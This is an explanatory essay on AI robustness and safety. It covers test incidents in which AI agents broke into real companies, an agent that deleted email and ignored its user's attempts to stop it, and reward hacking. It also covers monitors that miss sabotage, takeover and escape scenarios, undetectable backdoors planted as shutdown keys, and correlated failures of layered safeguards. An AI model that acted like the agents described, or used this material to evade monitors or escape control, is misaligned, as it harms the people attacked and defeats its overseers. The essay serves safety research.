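In all four runs, Opus 4.7 mistakenly attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. But the investigators found these runs by searching for break-ins, so the runs don't show how many other copies of the model would have left the real company alone.

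Copies of a model don't always behave identically. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. But a weakness that appears 30% of the time would still affect about 300 of 1,000 copies.

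Different models can also share a weakness, as when an attack on one Go program works on another. This is especially dangerous when one model checks another. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion the model had reached, that nothing real was at stake. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

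### If nobody ever achieves robustness

Gleave and his colleagues consider a future in which even the most capable AI systems always remain exploitable. Governments, companies, criminals and perhaps dangerous AI systems acting on their own might then constantly exploit one another's AI. This would be wasteful, but it would not necessarily be ruinous if most attacks transferred money or computing power instead of destroying things.

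Fear of retaliation might prevent the worst attacks, as it does between nuclear powers. Suppose an attack is worth *g* to the attacker. The victim has a probability *a* of identifying the attacker, and if it succeeds, it retaliates and imposes a loss *L*. The attack doesn't pay if

*a* · *L* > *g*

If victims identify attackers 90% of the time, the threatened loss must be slightly more than 1.1 times the attacker's gain to deter an attack. At 10%, it must be more than ten times the gain, and a threat to respond that harshly to a minor theft isn't very believable. Attackers might therefore keep to espionage, which is harder to notice, or to narrow operations such as Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

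Far more groups can attack computer systems than can launch nuclear missiles, and they can hide where an attack came from, whereas a missile can usually be traced to its launch site. Exploitable AI makes attackers even harder to identify, because an attack by a hijacked system appears to come from that system's owner. The breaches disclosed in July had no human attacker, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed them. A government that discovered such a break-in during a crisis might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

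Rivals could instead agree not to attack each other. Suppose each of two sides gains 2 by attacking and loses 5 if the other side attacks. Both get 0 if neither attacks, and −3 if both do. But each side gets 2 more by attacking, whatever the other does, so a promise alone isn't enough. AI systems might be able to commit more strongly by modifying themselves so that they provably can't attack anyone else who has signed the agreement.

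The other side would have to verify the modification, which could be very difficult. Somebody could also trick an exploitable system into breaking the agreement, or into concluding that the other side had broken it. Limits on which networks and machines a system can reach might therefore be more dependable than a commitment that relies on the system's judgement.

One system might also get so far ahead that it can defend itself against all the others. Rival developers might even build such a system together. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed international control of nuclear technology but never took effect, is a partial precedent. Whoever controlled the dominant system would have enormous power. A large lead might not make the system safe, either, since KataGo lost to a program that amateurs can beat. If everyone depended on the same system, a single blind spot could put them all at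 risk.

### Why the damage might stay limited

Gleave and his colleagues don't expect the exploitation of an AI system to directly cause a catastrophe. They argued in 2023 that most known failures under attack looked like incompetence, and that an incompetent system is unlikely to endanger humanity. The espionage campaign fits that description less well, because Claude did a lot of competent work for the attackers, though the campaign succeeded against only a handful of its targets.

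An exploitable system may still avoid the worst outcomes. Gleave and his colleagues imagine a self-driving car that gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. By mistake, it also gets 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Anyone with the stickers can make the car waste time circling, but crashing still carries a heavy penalty. The researchers would tolerate even an attack that temporarily diverted most of an AI system's resources, as long as it did no permanent harm and attackers eventually ran out of such exploits.

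Whether attackers would run out of tricks soon enough depends on how much damage each trick does. If a system has 200 exploitable weaknesses, and each causes $1 million in damage before someone permanently repairs it, the total loss can't exceed $200 million. If an attacker can use each weakness on 1,000 copies of the system before the repair, at $1 million per copy, the limit rises to $200 billion. There is no useful limit if one weakness leads to irreversible harm, or if repairs are as narrow as KataGo's were.

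A system that detects attacks and learns from them, as people often do, would be much harder to exploit repeatedly. But if a system learns during use, an attacker who can influence what it learns from may be able to teach it something harmful.

Detection was slow in the 2026 cases. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, and Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI had reported its own. That search missed the January incident, which investigators found in August. Once it knew about the problem, Anthropic paused tests, isolated them better, and added monitors that can stop a model before it acts. Newer models also behave harmfully less often, which suggests that developers can reduce this weakness, although they haven't removed it.

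Gleave and his colleagues also worry that a well-intentioned but exploitable system might fail to stop dangerous ones. A defender has to protect every important system, while an attacker may need only one way in. A defensive AI that obeys the law also can't enter other people's computers without permission, even to stop an attack, but a criminal's AI can. The defender may have more money, more computing power and the help of the authorities, but those advantages help much less if an attacker can trick the defender's AI into letting the attack proceed.

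## Could the blind spots of a dangerous AI system protect people?

An AI system with bad aims would have blind spots too, and these could protect people by ruining its plans, helping testers expose it, or letting people stop it through a weakness its developers had planted. All three protections work best while people still control the system, and much less well once it can retrain itself or spread to other computers.

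### Does a takeover need every skill at once?

Morris and colleagues point out that complex catastrophic acts, such as an attack with a biological weapon, usually require a combination of reasoning, programming and expert knowledge rather than a single narrow skill. A system with very uneven abilities may still need people to fill its gaps, and those people might notice what it is doing. Morris and colleagues think such a system is "arguably" less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities, but say researchers still have to test this.

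Suppose a plan has ten stages and the system has a 90% chance of getting through each. It completes the plan about 35% of the time. If its chance at just one stage is 5% instead, its overall chance falls to about 2%.

But the system might pay or persuade a person to do the stage it is bad at. If that person succeeds 60% of the time, the overall chance of success rises to 23%. One very strong skill, such as hacking or persuasion, may therefore be enough if the system can use it to get people to do the rest, just as dictators find people to run their power stations. The system could also choose a different plan.

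It also matters where the gaps are. In a podcast episode recorded in early July, Wiblin (2026) said models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. He described experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the difference between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting when AI will match people across the board. Seizing power would be extremely messy work, so such a gap would be a real obstacle while it lasted.

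The blogger titotal makes a similar argument in *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* and the discussion below it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking.) titotal argues that developers test a system on the work they built it for, so nobody will check the geopolitical judgement of an AI that designs paperclips. A robot that had read every manual on backflips would still probably fall over on its first try, and titotal thinks any takeover would include many such "backflip steps". In titotal's view, no collection of past examples could teach a system to run a secret worldwide conspiracy.

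One critic replied that a system trained in many fields would know it couldn't do a backflip, and would choose a plan without one or get a person to train it. The critic added that it could spend years gathering money and influence, and put off every risky step until it was ready. titotal agreed that working quietly through a company or a small country was the most plausible route, but still expected it to fail because it would involve many unpredictable people.

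The two sides are partly talking about different weaknesses. A system can plan around a weakness only if it has detected it. The critic's argument therefore works well for a missing skill, such as doing backflips, but much less well for mistakes like KataGo's, which the program usually detected too late.

### Will incompetent systems attack first?

In the same discussion, titotal distinguished the ability to attempt a takeover from the ability to succeed. If success takes far more ability, many systems will be able to try before any can succeed. Another critic doubted that the difference was large, since Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. titotal expected progress to be more like that of self-driving cars, which took much longer than predicted. A Go program can play itself very quickly, but a car has to encounter rare events on real roads.

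titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, developed this into an argument about warnings. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the enemy while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. Suppose 1,000 hostile AI systems are secretly preparing to attack, and each estimates how many years of preparation would give it an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years. Their estimates average ten, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack then comes from whichever system has the lowest estimate:

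chance that somebody attacks before year *t* = 1 − (1 − *F(t)*)ⁿ

*F(t)* is the chance that any one estimate is below *t*, and *n* is the number of systems. With these assumptions, the formula gives:

| Number of systems | Median time of first attack | Chance that it comes at least four years early | Chance that nobody attacks too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | Nearly 100% | Practically zero |
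| 10 | 7.0 years | 21% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 7% | 12.5% |

In a second version, developers release new systems over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years to one, and the systems' estimates become more accurate. Across 10,000 simulated runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. titotal presents all these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

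In another version, however, a competent system attacked first. Releases were spread over 50 years and the first systems needed 100 years to prepare, so even the most overconfident early systems were still preparing when much better ones arrived. When titotal cut the starting preparation time to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. As titotal acknowledges, an extremely fast rise in ability would also undermine the argument, because a system could go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone saw a failed attempt.

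Another weakness is that the estimates in the model are independent, whereas copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake. If 90% of the variation in the estimates came from errors that all 1,000 systems shared, the median time to the first attack would be about eight years instead of 3.6. A world with thousands of copies of three models might be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

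A cautious system might also wait until it was almost certain to win. titotal replies that waiting has risks, since people might discover the system or a stronger rival might replace it. A system that valued victory highly enough might attack even if its chance of winning were one in a million.

That also means an early attack could succeed. If each premature attempt had a 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one success. Failed attempts help people only if people respond before many have occurred.

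### Would people heed the warning?

titotal expects a strong response. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and airline passengers were still taking off their shoes two decades later. The Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades, despite what titotal calls a surprisingly low death toll.

The warning could also come from an AI without bad aims. Far more people would like to rob a bank or seize a company than rule the world, and those crimes are easier, so AI-assisted versions should come first. A well-meaning system could also cause a disaster by accident. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for soldiers. One clumsy attack might make people complacent, but titotal doubts that this would last through a series of increasingly serious ones.

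In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post written afterward, complained that society was mostly still not waking up to the risk, but suggested that the break-in might be the jolt it needed. The incident did prompt the search in which Anthropic found Claude's own break-ins, so one company's failure warned another.

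It was a less clear warning than the one titotal describes, because some of Claude's victims hadn't noticed anything and the systems weren't trying to take over the world. People could reasonably blame badly designed tests, and they might do the same after an early attempt by a system that really did have bad aims.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* warns that humanity's response to artificial superintelligence (ASI) could be extremely incompetent. One of its examples is a programming mistake at OpenAI that reversed a model's training signal. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce it in response to every prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. In another, a director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it,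 so she had to run to her computer.

These mishaps suggest that an attacker may not need to be very competent, because its chance of success depends on the defenders' blind spots as well as its own. They don't show how governments would respond to an openly hostile system.

### Getting a system to reveal its secrets

People might also use a dangerous system's blind spots against it. In the discussion under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Greenblatt suggested that a system open to manipulation would have trouble hiding information from testers. For example, if it had broken into a company's server, a jailbreak might get it to reveal this.

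The testers would have an advantage that usually belongs to attackers, because a single success would be enough to reveal what the system is hiding. If each independent attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts would be 99.3%.

But language models also make things up. If the same system invents a crime in one attempt out of 100, the testers will get about 50 false confessions and five true ones. Greenblatt therefore specifically discussed secrets that people can verify. Investigators can check a server's records for signs of a break-in, but they have no such records to check if a system says it plans to betray them next year.

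Greenblatt also mentioned more outlandish possibilities, such as fighting robot armies with adversarial inputs, which he thought implausible at first sight. But he suggested that armies should consider camouflage that fools several image-recognition systems as well as people, since some weapons already use such systems to find targets.

The Go attack makes all this look easier than it might be. Developers who test their own model have most of the Go attackers' advantages, but people facing a system that has escaped would have few of them:

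| | Go attack | Testing a model before release | Facing an escaped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target stay the same? | Yes | Yes, if testers reset it | Not if it learns or retrains itself |
| How many tries? | Millions | As many as testers can afford | Perhaps one |
| Is there a copy to practise on? | Yes | Yes | Only an older version |
| Are there fixed rules? | Yes | Testers set most of them | No |
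| Is success easy to recognise? | Yes, from the score | Yes, for secrets testers can verify | Often not |

Practice on an older version could still help, because attacks often transfer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that a Go player on the research team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the ring attack to Leela Zero, and then beat it frequently. The player could lose those first few games without serious consequences, but a failed attack on an escaped system could show that system which weakness to repair.

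### How long would the weakness last?

Gleave agreed with Greenblatt that exploitable weaknesses in the main system can be desirable, but he expected the useful period to be short. Using these weaknesses to test a system is worthwhile only once the system is dangerous and able to deceive people. If robustness is achievable, a system at that level may soon be able to improve itself until the tests stop working. He thought the weaknesses could still give an early warning. Developers who caught one deceptive system in time would learn a lot about what to expect from the next.

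Gleave's prediction depends on whether anyone can solve the problem of robustness at all. In 2023, he and his colleagues gave their subjective probabilities for when this would happen, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy:

| When robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
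| Never | 35% |

They had two main reasons to expect a solution after transformative AI. First, much of the world economy would depend on vulnerable systems, so spending on robustness could grow to match today's spending on information security or even a country's defence budget. Second, AI could do much of the research. But attackers would get better tools too, and if attack and defence improved at the same pace, the weaknesses would never disappear.

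Their low bar for "solved" is that nobody can practically exploit AI to cause a catastrophe. A commenter pointed out that an exploitable AI that had taken over the world would meet this bar, because nobody would be left in a position to exploit it.

A dangerous AI system may find it hard to repair its own weaknesses. It would have to find the weakness, get enough computing power to remove it, and avoid damaging its other abilities. KataGo remained exploitable after nine rounds of attack and defence. A system with bad aims would also risk changing those aims whenever it retrained itself, which might make it hesitate. But it may not need to repair a weakness that it can avoid. Unlike KataGo, which couldn't stop connecting its stones, a system that had escaped could refuse to talk to strangers.

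Whether an AI system keeps its blind spots depends more on who controls its training than on how intelligent it is. A model that can't alter itself keeps its weaknesses until its developers remove them. Greenblatt observed that exploits would be most important after AI systems had begun retraining themselves without permission, which is also when the systems could start removing their weaknesses. Morris and colleagues recommend watching for unusual strength in AI research and in learning new skills, because it may mean that a system will soon be able to improve itself.

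Developers might benefit from even a short period in which a system is exploitable. Gleave suggested that such a system, cut off from outside networks, could help them build a safer and more robust successor. A commenter on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* had a similar hope for AI that was very good at safety research but too limited to take over the world. The commenter doubted this combination was possible but gave it at least a 10% chance.

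### Planting a weakness on purpose

Natural weaknesses might disappear, so developers could try to add lasting ones. The simplest is ignorance. titotal suggested keeping AI systems ignorant of a few dangerous areas, such as biochemistry, and noted that nobody wants an image generator to understand quantum mechanics. Another reader wanted developers to instil lasting false beliefs that promote safety. But a capable general system can fill gaps in its knowledge by reading, and may notice when a belief doesn't fit the evidence. A third reader objected that another company would build the more knowledgeable version because it would be more useful.

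Greenblatt proposed making systems robust to nearly everything except a few secret inputs. Cryptographers had already shown that something like this is possible in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, found that a backdoor, or hidden way to control a system, can be completely undetectable (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

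Their first method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. Roughly, a model with the backdoor checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives whatever answer the owner wants. Otherwise, it answers exactly as it would have without the backdoor.

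A tester who can only submit inputs will practically never discover a planted weakness like this. If one random string in 2¹²⁸ were a valid signature, a billion billion guesses would have about one chance in 340 billion billion of finding one. By contrast, another program found the ring attack through practice.

Someone who read the model's code could still notice the part that checks signatures. The second method removes that clue. The person planting the backdoor uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector with the finished model and all its training data can't feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor, though the proof covers only certain learning methods that rely on randomly chosen features of the data.

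Goldwasser and her colleagues were warning about dishonest contractors who train models for other people, but a developer could use the same kind of backdoor for safety by hiding it from a dangerous AI. For example, a signed message could make the system shut down. This is appealing because, as long as the cryptographic assumptions hold, even a superhuman system with realistic computing power couldn't find the backdoor. But the proofs are about classifiers, and a shutdown signal for a general agent would have to override everything else the agent does.

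### Stolen keys and accidental removal

A system can also lose a backdoor that nobody has found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) showed how to weaken or remove some backdoors without detecting them, by working out the answer to one question from the system's answers to other, random-looking questions.

Suppose a model triples numbers, but the input 7 secretly triggers a wrong answer. A user who wants to triple 7 can pick a random number, such as 5,312, and ask the model to triple both 5,312 and 5,319, which is 7 more. The answers are 15,936 and 15,957, and their difference is 21, the right answer for 7. The user doesn't have to enter 7 or know that anything is wrong with it.

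This works because tripling has a simple mathematical structure. The methods that Goldwasser and her colleagues proved to work also depend on structure in the task, although they don't need access to the model's code. Writing a business plan has no comparable structure to use, so the result doesn't show that a general AI system could remove a planted weakness this way. But a system that retrained itself for an ordinary reason, such as improving its programming, could damage the weakness by accident, and its developers might not find out until they needed it.

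Theft is a more immediate problem. If every copy of a model obeys the same secret key, a thief who gets the key can control or disable them all. The dangerous system might steal the key itself, especially if it works on its developer's computers. The developer could divide the key among several people so that no one could use it alone, but using it in an emergency would then take longer.

The rightful holder could misuse the key too. BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, on a precedent from cryptography, the widely used random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which turned out to have a backdoor. Customers, auditors and foreign governments would have to trust a company heavily if it promised that its key could only shut a system down, because the secrecy that hides the backdoor from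 the AI also hides it from them.

### Chess without a queen

Some people compare the contest between humans and a far more intelligent AI to a chess game in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. A computer that easily beats the world champion may lose to a much weaker player if it starts without its queen. On this view, people don't have to outthink a superhuman system if they can handicap it enough, for instance by isolating it, monitoring it and limiting what it can do.

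The protection a handicap like this gives doesn't depend on the AI remaining ignorant of anything, because a missing queen would weaken even a perfect player. Pelrine relied on a blind spot when he gave KataGo nine extra stones and still won, and a better program wouldn't have made the mistake he exploited.

Training can reduce the effect of a handicap, however. Ordinary chess programs are designed for normal games, but some versions of the program Leela are built to start without a particular piece. The version that plays without a knight has reportedly been competitive with human grandmasters. The version that plays without its queen reportedly has a rating between 2,000, the level of a strong amateur, and 2,700, the level of a leading grandmaster, depending on how much time the players get. By the standard rating formula, a person rated 2,300 could expect to score 85% against an opponent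 rated 2,000 but only 9% against one rated 2,700.

The chess analogy is weakest where it assumes that the rules will hold. A chess program that starts without its queen can't put it back on the board, make a second move while its opponent is thinking, or bribe the referee. An AI system that escaped its developer's computers might copy itself to millions of others, earn money and recruit people, and each would reduce its handicap. People might also misjudge how limited a dangerous system is, or not realise that it has begun to act against them, whereas a chess player can see that the queen is missing and knows when the game has started.

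## Should researchers try to make AI systems more robust?

Researchers should probably try to make AI systems more robust, especially those used to train and check other AI, but a solution may come too late to rely on. In 2023, Gleave and his colleagues gave an 80% chance that the robustness problem would still be unsolved when transformative AI arrived. They were most enthusiastic about fault-tolerant alignment, partly because few people were working on it. This approach aims to keep AI safe even when some of the systems involved are exploitable.

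### Three possible futures

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers three cases, which differ in when researchers solve robustness. It sets a low bar, counting robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI to cause a catastrophe.

| When researchers solve robustness | Probability | What is exploitable | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | Earlier, weaker systems | Faster progress on robustness, and human inspection until then |
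| After transformative AI | 45% | The first transformative systems and their helpers | Protecting helpers from the systems they train |
| Never | 35% | Every system, however capable | Fault tolerance, and detecting attacks in time |

The first case is the easiest for safety. If progress is gradual, most of the exploitation will happen while people can still judge an AI system's work for themselves, so they have a good chance of noticing it. They could still miss something rare or subtle, such as one disguised circuit in a large network. Faster progress would help but might not be essential.

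In the second case, AI systems eventually outgrow their weaknesses, but developers have to protect them until then, during what Gleave and his colleagues call their "childhood". Keeping outsiders away looks challenging but possible. Developers can restrict who uses the system or train it on an isolated network, although isolation could be impractical if the system has to learn from the outside world. Isolation doesn't protect the helpers, because the main system is the threat to them and they have to interact with it to do their job. Developers can at least limit what the main system learns about the helpers.

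The third case has all the problems of the second, but permanently. Gleave and his colleagues find it plausible because better AI improves attacks as well as defences. They would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but not if attacks developed in 2040 did. Human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness, since cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Perfect robustness is possible in small enough domains, such as tic-tac-toe, where a program can be unbeatable, but no comparable method exists for open-ended work.

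These probabilities depend on when transformative AI arrives. Someone who expects it in several decades has more reason to hope for the first case than someone who expects it within a few years.

### Three objections to robustness research

Robustness research is attractive mainly because one solution might fix many problems. Reward hacking, misleading audits and hijacked assistants all involve a system failing on inputs that a person or training process selected to make it fail. But the FAR.AI essay also concludes that if a solution to reward hacking would solve many of the other problems too, finding it is probably about as hard as solving robustness in general, which many researchers have tried and failed to do.

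One objection to working on robustness is that the field is crowded and progress is slow. DiffPure, a leading defence of the time, classified 74% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 43% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Gleave and his colleagues knew of no AI system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

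But most of that research was about tiny changes to pictures. The essay recommends work on attackers who aren't limited to such changes, on language models and superhuman game programs, and on methods that guarantee only that a system will avoid catastrophic mistakes. Developers have made more progress since 2023 where they have worked directly on security, as the growing difficulty of jailbreaking shows.

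Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, describes one way to build a more robust helper. The researchers wrote rules about which content to allow and restrict, used the rules to generate artificial examples, and trained classifiers on them. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples. Such a classifier has a much narrower job than the chatbot it guards, so its developers have fewer kinds of mistake to prevent.

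Another objection is that robustness research may speed up general AI progress, because making a model more capable is one of the easiest ways to make it more robust. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary questions right and 50% of questions under attack, while a larger model gets 96% and 56%. The larger model is more robust, but the gap between its two scores is still 40 points, and its extra ability may create new dangers. A defence that raises the first model's score under attack to 70% and leaves its ordinary score at 90% would halve the gap. Gleave and his colleagues therefore want safety researchers to focus on closing the gap, not just on raising worst-case performance.

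The third objection is that a dangerous system could use the same research to remove its own weaknesses. Greenblatt raised this possibility, but he guessed that the benefits of solving robustness outweigh the downsides overall. He didn't think exploitable weaknesses would do much to keep a system's aims in line with people's. He also saw many important reasons to improve robustness, although he doubted that improving it was the best way to reduce the number of human ratings that reward models need.

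Developers could reduce this risk by making helpers robust first. Weaknesses in a dangerous main system can be useful to its testers, but developers rarely want any in a helper. Starting with helpers puts the effort where weaknesses do the most harm, and an internal checker may be able to bear a larger robustness tax than a commercial product. Some risk would remain, because a method that makes a reward model robust would probably work on the main system too.

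### Keeping helpers and the main system apart

Gleave and his colleagues compare robustness research to fixing flaws in computer programs, and fault-tolerant alignment to limiting what each program may do. A flaw in a calendar program matters less if the program can't open the user's bank account. Some core components still have to be trustworthy, but securing a few small ones is easier than securing everything.

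For AI, this means the main system shouldn't be able to query a helper, such as an auditing tool, whose scores it doesn't train on. Developers should run the audit in a closed test environment and keep the results out of training.

A 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues shows how training for robustness can go wrong. They trained image classifiers on slightly altered pictures. The classifiers then resisted the usual attacks but were still highly vulnerable to attacks built for a different network. The training had made the usual test useless without removing most of the weakness the test was supposed to measure.

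The drawback of separation is that a developer gains little from an audit it never acts on. As a compromise, developers could use some tests during development and keep others for a final check. Full separation is impossible when a helper provides the training score, so developers also need other methods.

### Do different safeguards fail together?

Developers can also use several helpers of different kinds, so that one may catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2026) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that by mid-2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both endorsed layered protection in published safety documents. Google DeepMind endorsed it for the risk of misuse, while OpenAI listed it as a core principle.

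A second layer adds less protection the more often the two fail together. If each of two checks misses a share *p* of dangerous cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* · *p* · (1 − *p*)

When each check misses 10%, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
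| 1 (always fail together) | 10% |

Adding a check that misses more problems can therefore be better than adding one that misses fewer. Suppose developers have a check that misses 10% of problems. Adding a second that misses 30%, independently of the first, leaves 3% undetected. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first check's, leaves 5.5%. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often favour safety techniques that fail in unusual ways over techniques that fail less often.

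They examined seven techniques and seven conditions that could make a technique fail. The conditions were reluctance to pay for safety, extreme or sudden jumps in ability, deception that begins early in training, collusion between AI systems, bad training on a narrow task that spreads to other behaviour, tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do, and safety training that carries over dangerously to new situations.

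| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People compare answers, and a reward model learns from their choices | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI judges answers using written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a judge picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
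| Scientist AI | A proposed system answers questions but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

All five conditions that could defeat RLHF could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so these three techniques are poor backups for one another, though they are cheap to add to existing models. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because only the last of the five conditions could defeat both. Scientist AI and iterated distillation would be expensive but have the fewest other problems. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to develop them.

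The counts are rough. Dung and Mai reached them by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis highly exploratory. They also discuss deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated distillation, but don't count either in their table.

Experiments show that language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of the trend. If this trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent of the models they check, just as people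 come to rely on them more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often chose a different one.

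Using different companies' models may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within a single provider, which fits poorly with the 2025 finding about developers. The two studies used different tasks, so the results could both hold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and another type of automated judge. However, some of those apparent errors may reflect disagreement between the human raters, and the study covered only two judges of that other type.

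All these judges read an answer and assess it. A check that examines a model's internal activity, or blocks certain actions whatever the reasons for them, might be less likely to fail in the same cases. Anthropic's monitors give some support for this, because the monitors that block actions caught the kind of break-in that the monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed.

Developers can also investigate whenever a single helper raises a warning, instead of letting the majority decide. The FAR.AI essay points out that several helpers can fail without disaster as long as one of them raises the alarm. But this rule produces more false alarms than a majority vote. If ten independent checks each raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, at least one will do so in about 40% of them. A capable main system could also fool different helpers at once by combining several attacks in one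 output.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Ordinary training needs a helper that is right the first time. If a reward model gives a high score to a bad answer, the main system learns from the mistake before anybody corrects it. Gleave suggested a way to undo that lesson:

1. Save a copy of the main system, called a checkpoint.
2. Train the main system for a while with the current reward model.
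3. Ask people to judge the results, and correct the reward model.
4. If the results were bad, return to the checkpoint and train again with the corrected reward model.
5. Move on only when people approve of the results.

The reward model can still be wrong, but it must not keep rewarding the same trick. The final system also never builds on training that rewarded a trick people have detected. This could matter a lot if learning to cheat on one task makes a model behave worse on others, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

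Repeating stages slows training. If training has 20 stages and each needs three attempts, the developer must run 60 attempts. Gleave expected his method to need far more human feedback than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the slowdown to measure how much the reward model's lack of robustness hinders training.

The full restarts that Wolf and colleagues tested are a cruder version of this method. They also tried alternatives, such as starting each round from a blend of earlier and later models, but these were less reliable. No study has yet tested Gleave's full procedure, with approval at every stage, on an advanced model. The procedure also can't remove a trick that fools the people giving approval.

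Comparing versions of the reward model could help with that last problem. If the main system turns out very differently when trained with a later version, one of the two versions may have been rewarding an exploit. People would then know where to look, even if neither result seemed suspicious by itself.

### Limiting optimisation with quantilisers

Developers can also limit how hard a system searches for a high score. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantiliser, which picks a good action at random instead of always picking the one that seems best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designers start with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, each weighted by its likelihood. The quantiliser ranks these actions by how well it expects them to turn out, then draws one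 at random from the best fraction *q*.

Suppose a heap contains 10,000 apples, and the only rotten one is also the shiniest. A person who picks at random gets it once in 10,000 tries, but a system that always picks the shiniest apple gets it every time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the shiniest 100 and gets it once in 100 tries. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a similar heap to explain why a random choice can be safe even when nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good.

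The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let *γ(a)* be the ordinary probability of action *a*, and *h(a)* the harm it does, which is never less than zero. By restricting the choice to a fraction *q*, the quantiliser can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *γ(a)* · *h(a)*

With *q* = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, and with *q* = 0.01, at most a hundred times. This limit holds even if the designers' measure of success ignores the harm. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit, because it may take an action that people would choose once in a billion times. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

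Best-of-*n* sampling, in which a reward model picks one of *n* answers from the original model, has a similar property. It can choose only answers the original model has produced, so no answer becomes more than *n* times as likely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that the method also comes close to the highest score any method could achieve for a given departure from the original model. But it takes a lot of computation, since choosing from 100 answers means generating all 100. Gleave and his colleagues suggest training a second model to imitate the selected answers, which would save that computation but might lose the exact limit of *n*.

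A hundredfold increase in risk isn't always safe. If ordinary behaviour causes one disaster per million decisions, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 might cause about 100.

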